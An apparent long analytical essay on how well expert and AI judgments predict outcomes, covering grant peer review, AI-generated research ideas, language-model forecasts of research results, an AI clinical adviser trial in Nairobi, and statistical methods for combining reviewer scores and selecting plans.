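YouWiN! awarded grants to some semi-finalists by lottery, so researchers could test whether the firms that judges scored higher benefited more from a grant. McKenzie and Sansone report that after three years, the effect of a grant did not vary with the score. During the first year, new firms with higher scores gained less from a grant, if anything. There is therefore no sign that awarding the lottery grants by score would have done more good. But the judges had been asked to pick likely successes,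 so these results don't show how well they could have predicted benefit if they had tried.

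## Assessments of AI research ideas and AI advice

Research ideas are easier to hold constant than business plans, which founders often change after an expert has judged them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out ideas almost exactly as written, then had experts score the results. Some of the ideas came from people and others from a language model, so the study also tests whether experts judge both kinds equally well.

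### Research ideas before and after execution

In an earlier study, experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, proposed new ways to prompt language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. Reviewers scored the proposals without knowing where they came from. For the new study, Si and colleagues asked 43 researchers which topics they preferred and gave each a random idea from those topics. Nineteen received an expert's idea and 24 received one of the agent's. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas and could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Each wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored, again without knowing the source of the idea.

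The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10. The last two columns show how closely the scores before and after execution matched across ideas from the same source.

| Score | People's ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after | Correlation, people's ideas | Correlation, model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
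| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The model's ideas scored significantly higher than people's on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. On effectiveness, they led by 1.17 points before execution and trailed by 0.66 afterwards. When the reviews of each idea are averaged into one score, the 0.66-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.27). It is significant if each of the 181 reviews is treated as a separate data point, but that test overstates the evidence because reviews of the same paper are not independent. The evidence for the change in scores is much stronger: the model's ideas lost 1.83 points more on effectiveness than people's did (p = 0.003). Reviewers had therefore overrated the model's ideas relative to people's, but the study does not establish that the model's ideas were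 worse.

Reviewers also showed little ability to rank ideas from the same source. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.11 between expected and actual effectiveness, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.41. The true correlation could be zero or as high as the best results for business plans. Noise in both sets of scores probably makes any relationship look weaker than it is.

### What the reviewers missed

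Many reviewers scored the proposals assuming the method would work. One called the outcome of an idea "pretty hard to predict" but thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, nearly all the reviewers took them into account. One gave a low overall score because a method did little better than a basic prompt asking the model to be empathetic.

Reviewers of the finished papers also noted weaknesses that reviewers had rarely mentioned when judging the proposals, such as high computing costs, missing comparisons with established methods, and measurements that other researchers did not use. Reviewers could have found some of the problems earlier by quickly checking the proposed datasets. One of the model's ideas called for a dataset that did not exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. But nobody could have checked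 whether a method beat a simple prompt without running it.

Si and colleagues considered whether the researchers had weakened the model's ideas by scaling them back. For six ideas, the researcher replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these proposals had excited a reviewer because it involved recruiting native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out the six ideas did not change the conclusions.

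Differences in effort are another possible explanation. Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on people's ideas and 94 on the model's. But those working on the model's ideas said they knew their topics better, and reviewers gave the two groups almost equal ratings for their code and for faithfulness to the original idea. Dropouts could also have affected the results, because 23 of the 66 people who started did not finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some actually stopped because the work was going badly, the results would overstate the quality of whichever group of ideas lost more of these projects.

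The model may also have been better at writing proposals than at coming up with ideas. People wrote all the final papers, which would have removed any advantage from the model's prose. If so, the writing misled reviewers who were supposed to judge the idea. The study cannot separate the appeal of the writing from the appeal of the idea. It also covers only prompting methods and one model from 2024, so newer models' ideas might hold up better.

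Developers still often evaluate idea generators without carrying out the ideas. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) report in *IdeaScientist* that a language model scored their system's proposals 14% higher than those of the best open-source competitor, mainly because of greater novelty. They note that running the experiments would be costly and would mix the quality of an idea with the skill of whoever implements it. Those are fair reasons to score proposals instead, but in Si's study the novelty scores given to proposals had almost no correlation with those given to the finished papers.

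### Forecasting which of two ideas will work better

Asking which of two ideas will perform better is less vague than asking for a score from 1 to 10. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that an earlier paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. They counted a method as better if it won on more of that paper's benchmarks (standard tests), and they required at least three benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers. On 1,585 new pairs, the system chose the better method 77% of the time.

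Twenty-five NLP (natural-language processing) researchers also judged 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each pair and spending about nine minutes per judgment. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). These pairs were harder than average, so the experts' 48.9% is not comparable with the system's 77%. The seven-pair difference is also weak evidence that the system is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

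Low agreement among the experts helps explain their poor result. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between conference reviewers. But if five people answered by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. Taking the majority of five opinions cannot help much when the experts agree so little. Picking the best expert on each topic in hindsight raised accuracy to 60%, but a funder would not know in advance whom to pick.

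To make sure the system had not already seen the answers when it scored 77%, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to date from after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts, such as picking the newer idea, which usually wins because authors seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one. Its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not lead the system to choose it.

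Someone judging these descriptions still has a subtler advantage over someone judging a plan. A language model wrote the descriptions from finished papers, with instructions to leave out the results. But a finished paper describes the version of a method that its authors kept after testing, often including choices made because they worked.

Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished work avoids most of these problems. It used 35 unreleased projects that researchers had carried out for Si's work on AI-generated ideas, and the system's accuracy was 63.6%. The correlation of 0.11 for Si's reviewers corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 54%, assuming normal distributions. The system may therefore have been more accurate than the reviewers on such ideas, but 35 projects are too few to be sure. The 63.6% is still a better guide than the 77% to how the system would perform on new plans.

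### Smaller models and older results

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried the same task with much smaller models. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark results. After training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was right on 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training.

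Both teams showed the models each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule. A model that always chose the longer description would score about 50% if length were unrelated to success. Wen and colleagues describe untrained models, which scored around 50%, as no better than random guessing, but that score may reflect some ability. The human experts judged each pair only once, so they would have scored 50% by guessing.

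Leakage is a more serious concern for the small model than for Wen's system. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets covered the same years. Qwen3's pretraining data could also have included many of the papers and leaderboards. Because the leaderboards span years of rapid progress, the model could often pick the better idea by recognising the more modern technique. Most of the trained versions favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the largest gaps in performance.

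Mule and colleagues therefore built another test from leaderboards outside NLP, using papers from 2024 onwards. Accuracy fell to 46% for the same model and 49% for the best version, about level with GPT-5's 46%. The newer papers may explain the drop, but this test also covered unfamiliar fields and included close contests that the main test had left out. On Wen's test pairs, the best version scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for untrained GPT-4.1 and 77% for Wen's own trained system. Qwen3 dates from 2025, so its training data may also include some of the papers behind those pairs.

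A model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to how accurate its predictions are. One version of the small model, trained to explain its choices, ended up repeating three or four sentences before every answer, yet it was right on 73% of the main test pairs. Another sometimes justified its choice by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates, and it was right on 71%. In Wen's study, training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning left its accuracy at 48%, while training it on the answers alone raised it to 77%.

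### Choosing experiments

Researchers usually choose a series of experiments and learn from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill by its results. In each of eight AI research tasks, a person or a model proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported what happened. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Because the same agent did the programming in every run, differences in the final scores should mostly reflect how well the person or model chose and interpreted experiments.

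Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They paid the experts to review the literature first, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

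The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest ones began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The tasks also suit models because they provide quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had the scoring method when they worked, so it is unclear how much their results would have fallen without it.

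TasteVal tests whether someone can find good experiments, which is different from scoring a plan that somebody else wrote. In a separate test closer to plan scoring, Jaffe and Sherburn had models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and predict their scores. The models could also see earlier results from the same series. The error measure divides each miss by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Assuming that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61. Repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the results vary between runs. The best models had errors about halfway between these two figures. The test compared only models, so it does not show whether experts would have predicted the scores better.

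### What past experiments add

Models in that test always had some earlier results to learn from. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records help. Its 2,653 experiments came from nine settings, such as training small language models or making a model run faster, and had used about 172,000 H100-hours in total. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each new change would improve performance, with or without records of past experiments in its prompt. The researchers gave the same records to two statistical methods, one that averages the results of similar experiments and one that fits a regression.

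The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual improvements. The two columns cover different sets of experiments, so comparisons are valid only within a column.

| Method | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Average of similar experiments | 0.56 | 0.36 |
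| Regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |

When the records came from the same setting, even the simple methods did better on average than a leading language model without records. They did much worse when the records came from elsewhere. For example, a change involving Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters, had usually helped in other settings, so the averaging method predicted an improvement, but performance fell because the new setting already used Muon. Claude predicted the size of the fall almost exactly without seeing any records. General knowledge was thus most useful for recognising when past results did not apply.

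Records helped Claude more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, Claude's correlation was 0.89 with records and low reasoning effort, but at most 0.65 without records at any level of effort. Records also helped Claude choose three of 16 candidate experiments in that setting, reducing the average loss from missing the best one from 21% to 5% of the loss from choosing at random.

Leakage from published results is less likely here because Wang and colleagues ran the experiments themselves. For the test with records from other settings, they also removed near-copies of the change Claude had to predict. The correlations are far higher than those between grant scores and citations, but the task is also much easier. A grant panel has to predict what a team will discover over several years, while these results arrive quickly under fixed conditions. The changes also range from small adjustments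 to new designs, which gives a forecaster large differences to detect.

Wang and colleagues did not test human researchers, so it is unclear whether people would gain as much from the same records. Few experts in earlier studies had similar records. The Canadian invention analysts, for example, seldom learned which inventions had sold.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

A study of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, is a rare case in which researchers collected both expert grades and later outcomes for work done with AI. Penda introduced a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. It randomly gave about half of its clinicians access, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

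A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI adviser. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They made treatment errors in about 49% of visits, compared with 57% for clinicians without it. But when Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

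The two results are consistent. The fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a 12% reduction, about the same as the fall in treatment errors. Penda had follow-up answers for only about 39% of visits, and a sample of that size would reliably detect only a reduction of about a fifth or more. The missing answers could also have distorted the comparison if patients who recovered differed from the others in their willingness to answer the phone.

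The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They also judged care from written notes, and the adviser prompted clinicians to record missing details, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping.

Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the notes. The AI group had 22% fewer treatment errors according to GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% fewer according to physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1's ratings of how well clinicians had taken a patient's history matched physicians' ratings more often than physicians matched one another. This agreement does not show which estimate of the benefit is closer to the truth. GPT-4.1 and the AI adviser also came from the same company and may apply similar standards for good notes.

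### The later trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a nearly identical adviser at Penda in a trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. They followed up with almost all the patients, and experts who did not know which clinicians had the adviser decided whether each treatment had failed within 14 days. A failure could be a return visit with the same symptoms, emergency care, or harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. The outcome was still partly an expert judgment, but it was based on what happened to the patient after the visit.

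Experts again rated the AI group higher. Among 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in that group for both diagnosis and treatment plan. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other.

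The trial could rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by 13%. Detecting a 13% reduction in the failure rate would take around 130,000 patients, allowing for similarities among patients who see the same clinician.

Most patients at these clinics recover whether or not their treatment is ideal. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the adviser, yet only about 2% of treatments failed in the trial. Even if errors had caused every failure, fewer than one error in 25 would have led to a failure within two weeks. The physicians' ratings could therefore be right about the errors and still predict very little about recovery. Some errors, such as missing high blood pressure, may do harm later, and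 unnecessary antibiotics can harm people other than the patient.

Both studies compare group averages, which cannot show whether the visits with the worst ratings had the worst outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release the individual ratings for the 2,000 visits together with clinical outcomes. At a failure rate of 2%, about 40 of those patients would have had a treatment failure, which should be enough to detect a link if the ratings predict failure with an AUC of about 0.62 or higher.

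## How to collect and combine judgments

A funder can choose how many reviewers to ask, what to ask them, whether they confer and how to combine their answers, but it has little control over how well any one reviewer predicts results.

### How many judges

Suppose each judge's scores correlate with the outcome at r₁, and any two judges' scores correlate with each other at ρ. The average of k judges then correlates with the outcome at

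r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

When scores and outcomes are measured in standard deviations, the average has the same covariance with the outcome as one judge's scores, r₁. But its variance falls from 1 to (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k as the judges' separate errors cancel. Dividing r₁ by the square root of that variance gives the formula. The table shows the results when r₁ is 0.2.

| Correlation between judges | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Limit |
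|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

If judges' ratings correlate at 0.3 with each other and a single judge's ratings correlate at 0.20 with outcomes, averaging in two more judges raises the correlation with outcomes to 0.27. Adding another seven raises it only to 0.33. More judges can't raise it above 0.37, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

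Disagreement is therefore not a fault in itself. If the members of two groups are equally accurate individually, the group that disagrees more has the more accurate average. The UK's National Institute for Health Research deliberately picks reviewers with different expertise, including patients. Sorrell, Mcardle and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications on funding board*, analysed 1,561 of the institute's reviews. A single reviewer's score predicted the funding board's decision with an AUC of 0.62, while each application's average score had an AUC of 0.75, which roughly doubles the correlation. With 5.6 reviewers per application, the formula gives a doubling if reviewers' scores correlate with each other at only about 0.08.

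Sorrell and colleagues found no substantial improvement beyond four reviewers, but their data were unlikely to show one. Only 38 applications in this analysis had exactly four reviewers, and the 95% interval for their AUC ran from 0.59 to 0.91, much wider than the rise of about 0.05 that the formula predicts between four reviewers and seven. The board had also seen the reviewers' scores before deciding, so the study measures how much reviewers influenced the board, not how well they could predict.

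To estimate how often different judges would have changed a decision, Mayo and colleagues (2006) compared pairs of reviewers with an 11-member committee on 32 proposals at McGill University. Wang reports that with only two reviewers, even the best-ranked proposal had a 9% to 35% chance of going unfunded, because the result depended on who the two were.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, resampled the scores of Australian panels of seven to 13 members to imitate slightly different panels. Of the 620 funded proposals, 59% lost funding in at least one resample. Of all 2,705 proposals, 9% always won funding, 61% never did and 29% sometimes did. The 59% sounds worse than it is, because it includes proposals that dropped out only once. But the members had heard each other's views before scoring, and Graves and colleagues expected two separate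 panels to differ more than the resamples did.

Larger panels were more consistent and added little expense, because reviewing made up only 9% of the scheme's A$47.9 million cost, while applicants' time made up 85%. Expanding panels to 11 members, the largest size tested, cost about A$18,500 (3% of an average grant) for each additional proposal that landed clearly on one side of the funding line. Another way to get more reviews is to have applicants assess each other's proposals. *Applicants as reviewers* describes a trial in which each applicant wrote four or five reviews, which gave every proposal about ten.

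Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals. They estimated that three reviewers have a combined reliability of only 0.2, and that it would take 12 to reach 0.5. But NIH had eventually funded all 48 projects, half of them after revision, and a narrow range of quality lowers agreement as well as validity. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, make a similar point about a study that found no agreement among reviewers of top-quality proposals.

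Recommended numbers of reviewers vary enormously because they serve different aims. In *Menage a Quoi?*, Snell (2015) recommended five because adding more made decisions only slightly more consistent. Graves and colleagues cite an estimate of 38,416 reviews per application, which would give more precision than anyone needs to choose between proposals. It is the number required to estimate an average score to within 0.01 of a point, with 95% confidence, when scores have a standard deviation of one point.

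### What to ask

NIH labels its scores with words such as "exceptional" and "outstanding" but deliberately lets reviewers decide what the words mean. A funder could instead ask reviewers for the probability of a defined result, such as a successful replication within five years, then check their answers and tell them how accurate they were. Asking about the outcome itself may also help, since NeurIPS reviewers' answers about impact predicted citations somewhat better than their overall scores did.

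Many funders ask for both separate ratings and an overall impression. NIH reviewers rate significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment, then give an overall score that is not calculated from the five ratings by a fixed formula. Wang cites research by Franzoni and colleagues (2026) showing that reviewers weight such criteria implicitly and unevenly. With separate ratings, the funder can choose the weights and later check which criteria predicted outcomes.

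A funder should not choose criteria by reviewer agreement alone, because it could end up grading investigators' reputations. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. Ratings of a proposal's significance would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

Using more criteria does not substitute for using more judges. The averaging formula also applies to one person's ratings on several criteria, but these tend to correlate because a reviewer who likes a proposal rates it higher on every criterion. If five such ratings correlate at 0.6, averaging them raises validity by about 21%, compared with 51% for averaging five judges whose ratings correlate at 0.3.

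### Whether judges should confer

Discussion makes the members of a panel agree more with each other, but it does not seem to bring them closer to other panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers into four mock NIH panels, which assessed overlapping sets of 25 real cancer research applications. Three reviewers scored each application before the meeting. During discussion, the gap between their highest and lowest scores shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.9. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, however, the gap between the panels' averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. With so few applications, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.051), but nothing suggests that the panels converged.

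Two panels that reviewed the same application each worked out for themselves what the scores meant. Both began with an average of 3.0. In one panel, the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three reviewers changed their 4s to 5s. In the other, the reviewers' average stayed at 3.0.

In an earlier Finnish experiment, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned reviewers to two panels that scored the same 65 applications. Wang reports that the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it. Wang also cites Carpenter and colleagues (2015), who studied many panels and found that discussion moved about one in ten applications across a likely funding cutoff, more often down than up.

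Discussion raises ρ, the correlation between judges, so a panel of 12 that has conferred may provide little more information than a few independent judges. Agreement among the panel's final scores also doesn't show how reliable they are, because another panel might have agreed just as closely on a different score. The NeurIPS committees, whose members also conferred, reached different decisions on some of the same papers. A funder with 12 reviewers could learn more by having two separate panels of six score the same proposals than by using one panel of 12.

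Some of the convergence is probably deference. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* describes an experiment in which 47.1% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing invented ones attributed to other experts, compared with none in a control group that saw no scores. NIH's procedure adds to the pressure to agree, because panel members who want to score outside the range set by the assigned reviewers have to say so openly.

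Meetings may still improve the reviews themselves. In an exploratory study, *Meetings that matter*, Oxley (2025) finds that reviewers who expect to defend their views to colleagues can read applications more systematically. A colleague may also point out a fatal flaw that the others missed.

Group forecasting is designed to keep these benefits without requiring consensus. In the repliCATS procedure, for example, members discuss a claim but give their final estimates privately. Forecasters also answer a question with a definite result, so organisers can score their probabilities and tell them whether they were overconfident. Grant reviewers rarely get such feedback. The replication forecasters predicted much better than grant panels, but they had an easier task, so the procedure may not explain the difference. A funder that stores scores from before and after its meetings could eventually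 test which set predicts outcomes better.

### Combining the scores

A plain average of reviewers' scores is hard to beat, although it needs some adjustment for differences in leniency. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, cite a statistical analysis of 18,959 NIH proposals which estimated that reviewer bias affected about 25% of funding decisions. Subtracting each reviewer's usual score from their scores removes consistent leniency, but only if reviewers have scored enough proposals to show what their usual score is and none of them received an especially good batch.

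Golden tickets address the opposite worry, that averaging can reject a proposal which one reviewer rightly loves. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. In one set of Swiss data, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line, so there would be plenty of candidates.

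The best test so far is Wang's comparison of rejected conference papers, in which ranking by the panel's average score beat ranking by lone enthusiasm by 7.75 citation percentiles. Choosing papers by their single highest score gained 5.6 percentiles over a lottery, nearly as much as the 6.6 gained by using the average. But papers with a high top score usually have a high average too, and the top score's advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers matched on year, number of reviewers and average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The papers with such a reviewer ranked only 0.17 citation percentiles higher (95% interval −2.60 to 2.76).

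This is indirect evidence about grants. The reviewers judged finished computer science papers, and the outcome was average citations rather than the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to find. The reviewers also didn't use tickets. A reviewer with only one would presumably save it for a proposal they believed in strongly, and that belief may rest on knowledge that a score doesn't convey. Wang cites a study by Goldstein and Kearney (2024) of the US energy research agency ARPA-E, whose programme directors tended to pick proposals that divided reviewers. The study found no significant reduction in short-term project performance from these choices.

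### Combining probabilities

Averaged probabilities are often too close to 50%. Suppose five forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%. Someone with all five pieces would multiply the odds and get about 69 to 1, or 99%. If all five had found the same piece, 70% would be right.

Real groups fall somewhere in between, so forecasting teams often push the average away from 50%:

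log-odds of the combined forecast = a × average log-odds

Here the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The organisers estimate a from earlier questions with known answers. In the example, a should be 5 if the evidence is all independent and 1 if it is all shared. A value of 1.5 turns 70% into 78%. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Mellers, won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA in the early 2010s. It used this kind of adjustment and gave more weight to forecasters with good records.

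The adjustment can make a shared bias worse. For example, prices in the early replication markets were already too high on average, so pushing the average further above 50% would have increased the error. The adjustment also leaves the order of the combined forecasts unchanged, so it doesn't help a funder that only wants a ranking.

### Statistical rules

A funder can also use a formula to weigh the judgments. Psychologists have compared statistical rules with expert judgment since the 1950s, mostly in medicine and psychology, and the rules have usually done at least as well.

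One reason is that a formula gives the same answer every time. Suppose a reviewer's overall scores correlate with outcomes at 0.2, and a weighted sum of the reviewer's own separate ratings explains half the variance in those overall scores. If the other half is noise, the weighted sum would correlate with outcomes at 0.2/√0.5, or 0.28. A funder can build the weighted sum without any outcome data, because its weights are fitted to the reviewer's overall scores. But if the other half contains insight about unusual proposals, the weighted sum omits it.

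Rules fitted to outcomes have done well in several of the fields described above. In the Nigerian business competition, models based on a few facts about the owner and firm predicted survival better than the judges' scores. In the replication studies, a rule based only on p-values classified results as accurately as the early prediction markets. Such rules depend on the future resembling the past. In the tests with AI research experiments, a regression did much worse when it was fitted to records from other settings, because it had no means of excluding old results that no longer applied. Experts are therefore most useful for supplying ratings that a formula can combine and for spotting cases the formula was not built for.

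### Near-ties and partial lotteries

However a funder combines its scores, some proposals will end up too close to separate. The *PRAC Report* from NHMRC, the Australian council whose panels Graves studied, acknowledges that scores cluster and that its system is sensitive to small variations near the cut-off. In a partial lottery, the funder supports the clearly strongest proposals, rejects the clearly weakest and draws at random from the rest. Graves and colleagues proposed this in 2011, when they knew of no research funder that used random allocation. The Health Research Council of New Zealand now uses a ballot in one scheme, after peer reviewers have screened the applications.

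The funder has to decide how many proposals to put in the middle group. *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking of Peer-Reviewed Grant* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues) describes a Swiss method that estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is. The funder can then limit the draw to proposals whose plausible ranks fall on both sides of the funding line.

Compared with funding by rank, the expected loss per award in the draw is

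r × (average score of those that ranking would have funded − average score of everyone in the draw)

with scores and outcomes in standard deviations. The loss is zero if the scores are equal, or if they do not predict outcomes within the group. Otherwise it is usually small. Suppose the group's scores are spread evenly over 0.4 standard deviations, half of the group will win, and r is 0.2. Ranking would pick proposals averaging 0.1 above the group, so the draw costs 0.02 standard deviations per award. Even a draw among everyone between the 3rd and 20th percentiles would cost only about 0.05.

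But proposals with equal scores can still differ in merit. Suppose three reviewers with the validity and agreement assumed earlier (0.2 and 0.3) leave a set of proposals tied. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, getting two new independent reviews of each proposal and funding the half with the better new reviews would improve the average outcome by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with a draw. That takes four extra reviews per award, which is little work compared with the median of 22 working days that Australian applicants spent on a proposal. A funder could therefore get more reviews of nearly tied proposals first, then hold the draw among those that remain close.

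A draw has advantages besides supplying outcome data for testing the scores. Fang and Casadevall argue that when money is tight, one negative reviewer can keep a proposal from being funded, which gives a few people great power over a field. Random choice limits that power and stops panels from settling ties by reputation.

Critics can object that funders who use a lottery seem to be giving up on judgment. According to surveys that Wang cites, scientists reject purely random funding but accept a lottery once peer review has screened the proposals, and applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured it by about two to one. A lottery also creates new cutoffs at the edges of the middle group, where a tiny difference in score can move a proposal from no chance of funding to an even chance. The funder can soften these cutoffs by giving better-scored proposals more tickets.

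## What the correlations imply for people who grade AI reasoning

An AI system can write another research plan for far less than it costs to carry one out, so a grader can usually choose from many, which makes even weak judgment useful. But if developers train the system to score well with the grader, a correlation between scores and outcomes measured before training may no longer hold.

### The gain from picking the best plan

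Suppose a system writes n plans for a task, a grader scores them, and the developer carries out the one with the highest score. The selection gain is how much better the outcome is, on average, than if the developer had picked a plan at random. In standard deviations of the outcome, it is

selection gain = r × E(n)

where r is the correlation between scores and outcomes, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. E(n) is 1.54 for ten plans and 2.51 for 100. The winner's score is on average E(n) standard deviations above the mean, and the best straight-line prediction of its outcome is r times that.

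| Correlation r | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 |

Researchers found a correlation of about 0.1 between expert evaluations and outcomes for funded grants and for the AI research ideas that Si and colleagues had people carry out. For recent forecasts of replications, the correlation reached about 0.45.

At r = 0.3, the best-scored of ten plans does better than a randomly chosen plan only 63% of the time, so any single choice may well disappoint. The gain is still worthwhile if the developer makes many such choices. If the plans' payoffs have a standard deviation of $100,000, picking the best-scored of ten adds $46,000 per project on average, which is probably much more than writing and grading nine extra plans costs.

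Improving a grader's judgment helps more than giving the grader more plans to choose from. A grader whose scores correlate with outcomes at 0.3 gains about as much by choosing from three plans as a grader with a correlation of 0.1 gains by choosing from 100.

The correlation in the formula must be the one among the plans being compared. A grader may be good at telling promising projects from hopeless ones but unable to rank ten plans that one model wrote for the same project. Such plans also tend to resemble each other, so their outcomes vary less and a gain of one standard deviation is a smaller improvement.

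The winner's score also overstates its merit, meaning the best forecast of its outcome that anyone could make from the plan. At r = 0.3, the highest-scoring of 100 plans scores 2.51 standard deviations above average, on average, but its outcome is expected to be 0.75 above average. Part of the difference is luck in the outcome, and the rest is error in the score. If merit accounts for 20% of the variance in outcomes, the scores correlate with merit at 0.3/√0.2, or 0.67. The winner's merit is then 1.68 standard deviations above average, a third less than its score. This gap arises because a plan is more likely to win if the grader overrated it. Another grader who played no part in the choice could give a fairer score, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

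### One grade against one result

A developer could instead wait to see how a plan turns out, though a single result is also a noisy sign of whether the plan was good.

Suppose half of a system's plans are careful and half are careless, and that careful plans succeed 60% of the time and careless ones 40%. Someone who judged whether a plan was careful only by whether it succeeded would be right 60% of the time. A grader who can tell careful plans from careless ones 70% of the time is more accurate and doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Yet this grader would look almost useless in a study that compared grades with outcomes, because plans graded as careful would succeed 54% of the time and the others 46%, a correlation of only 0.08.

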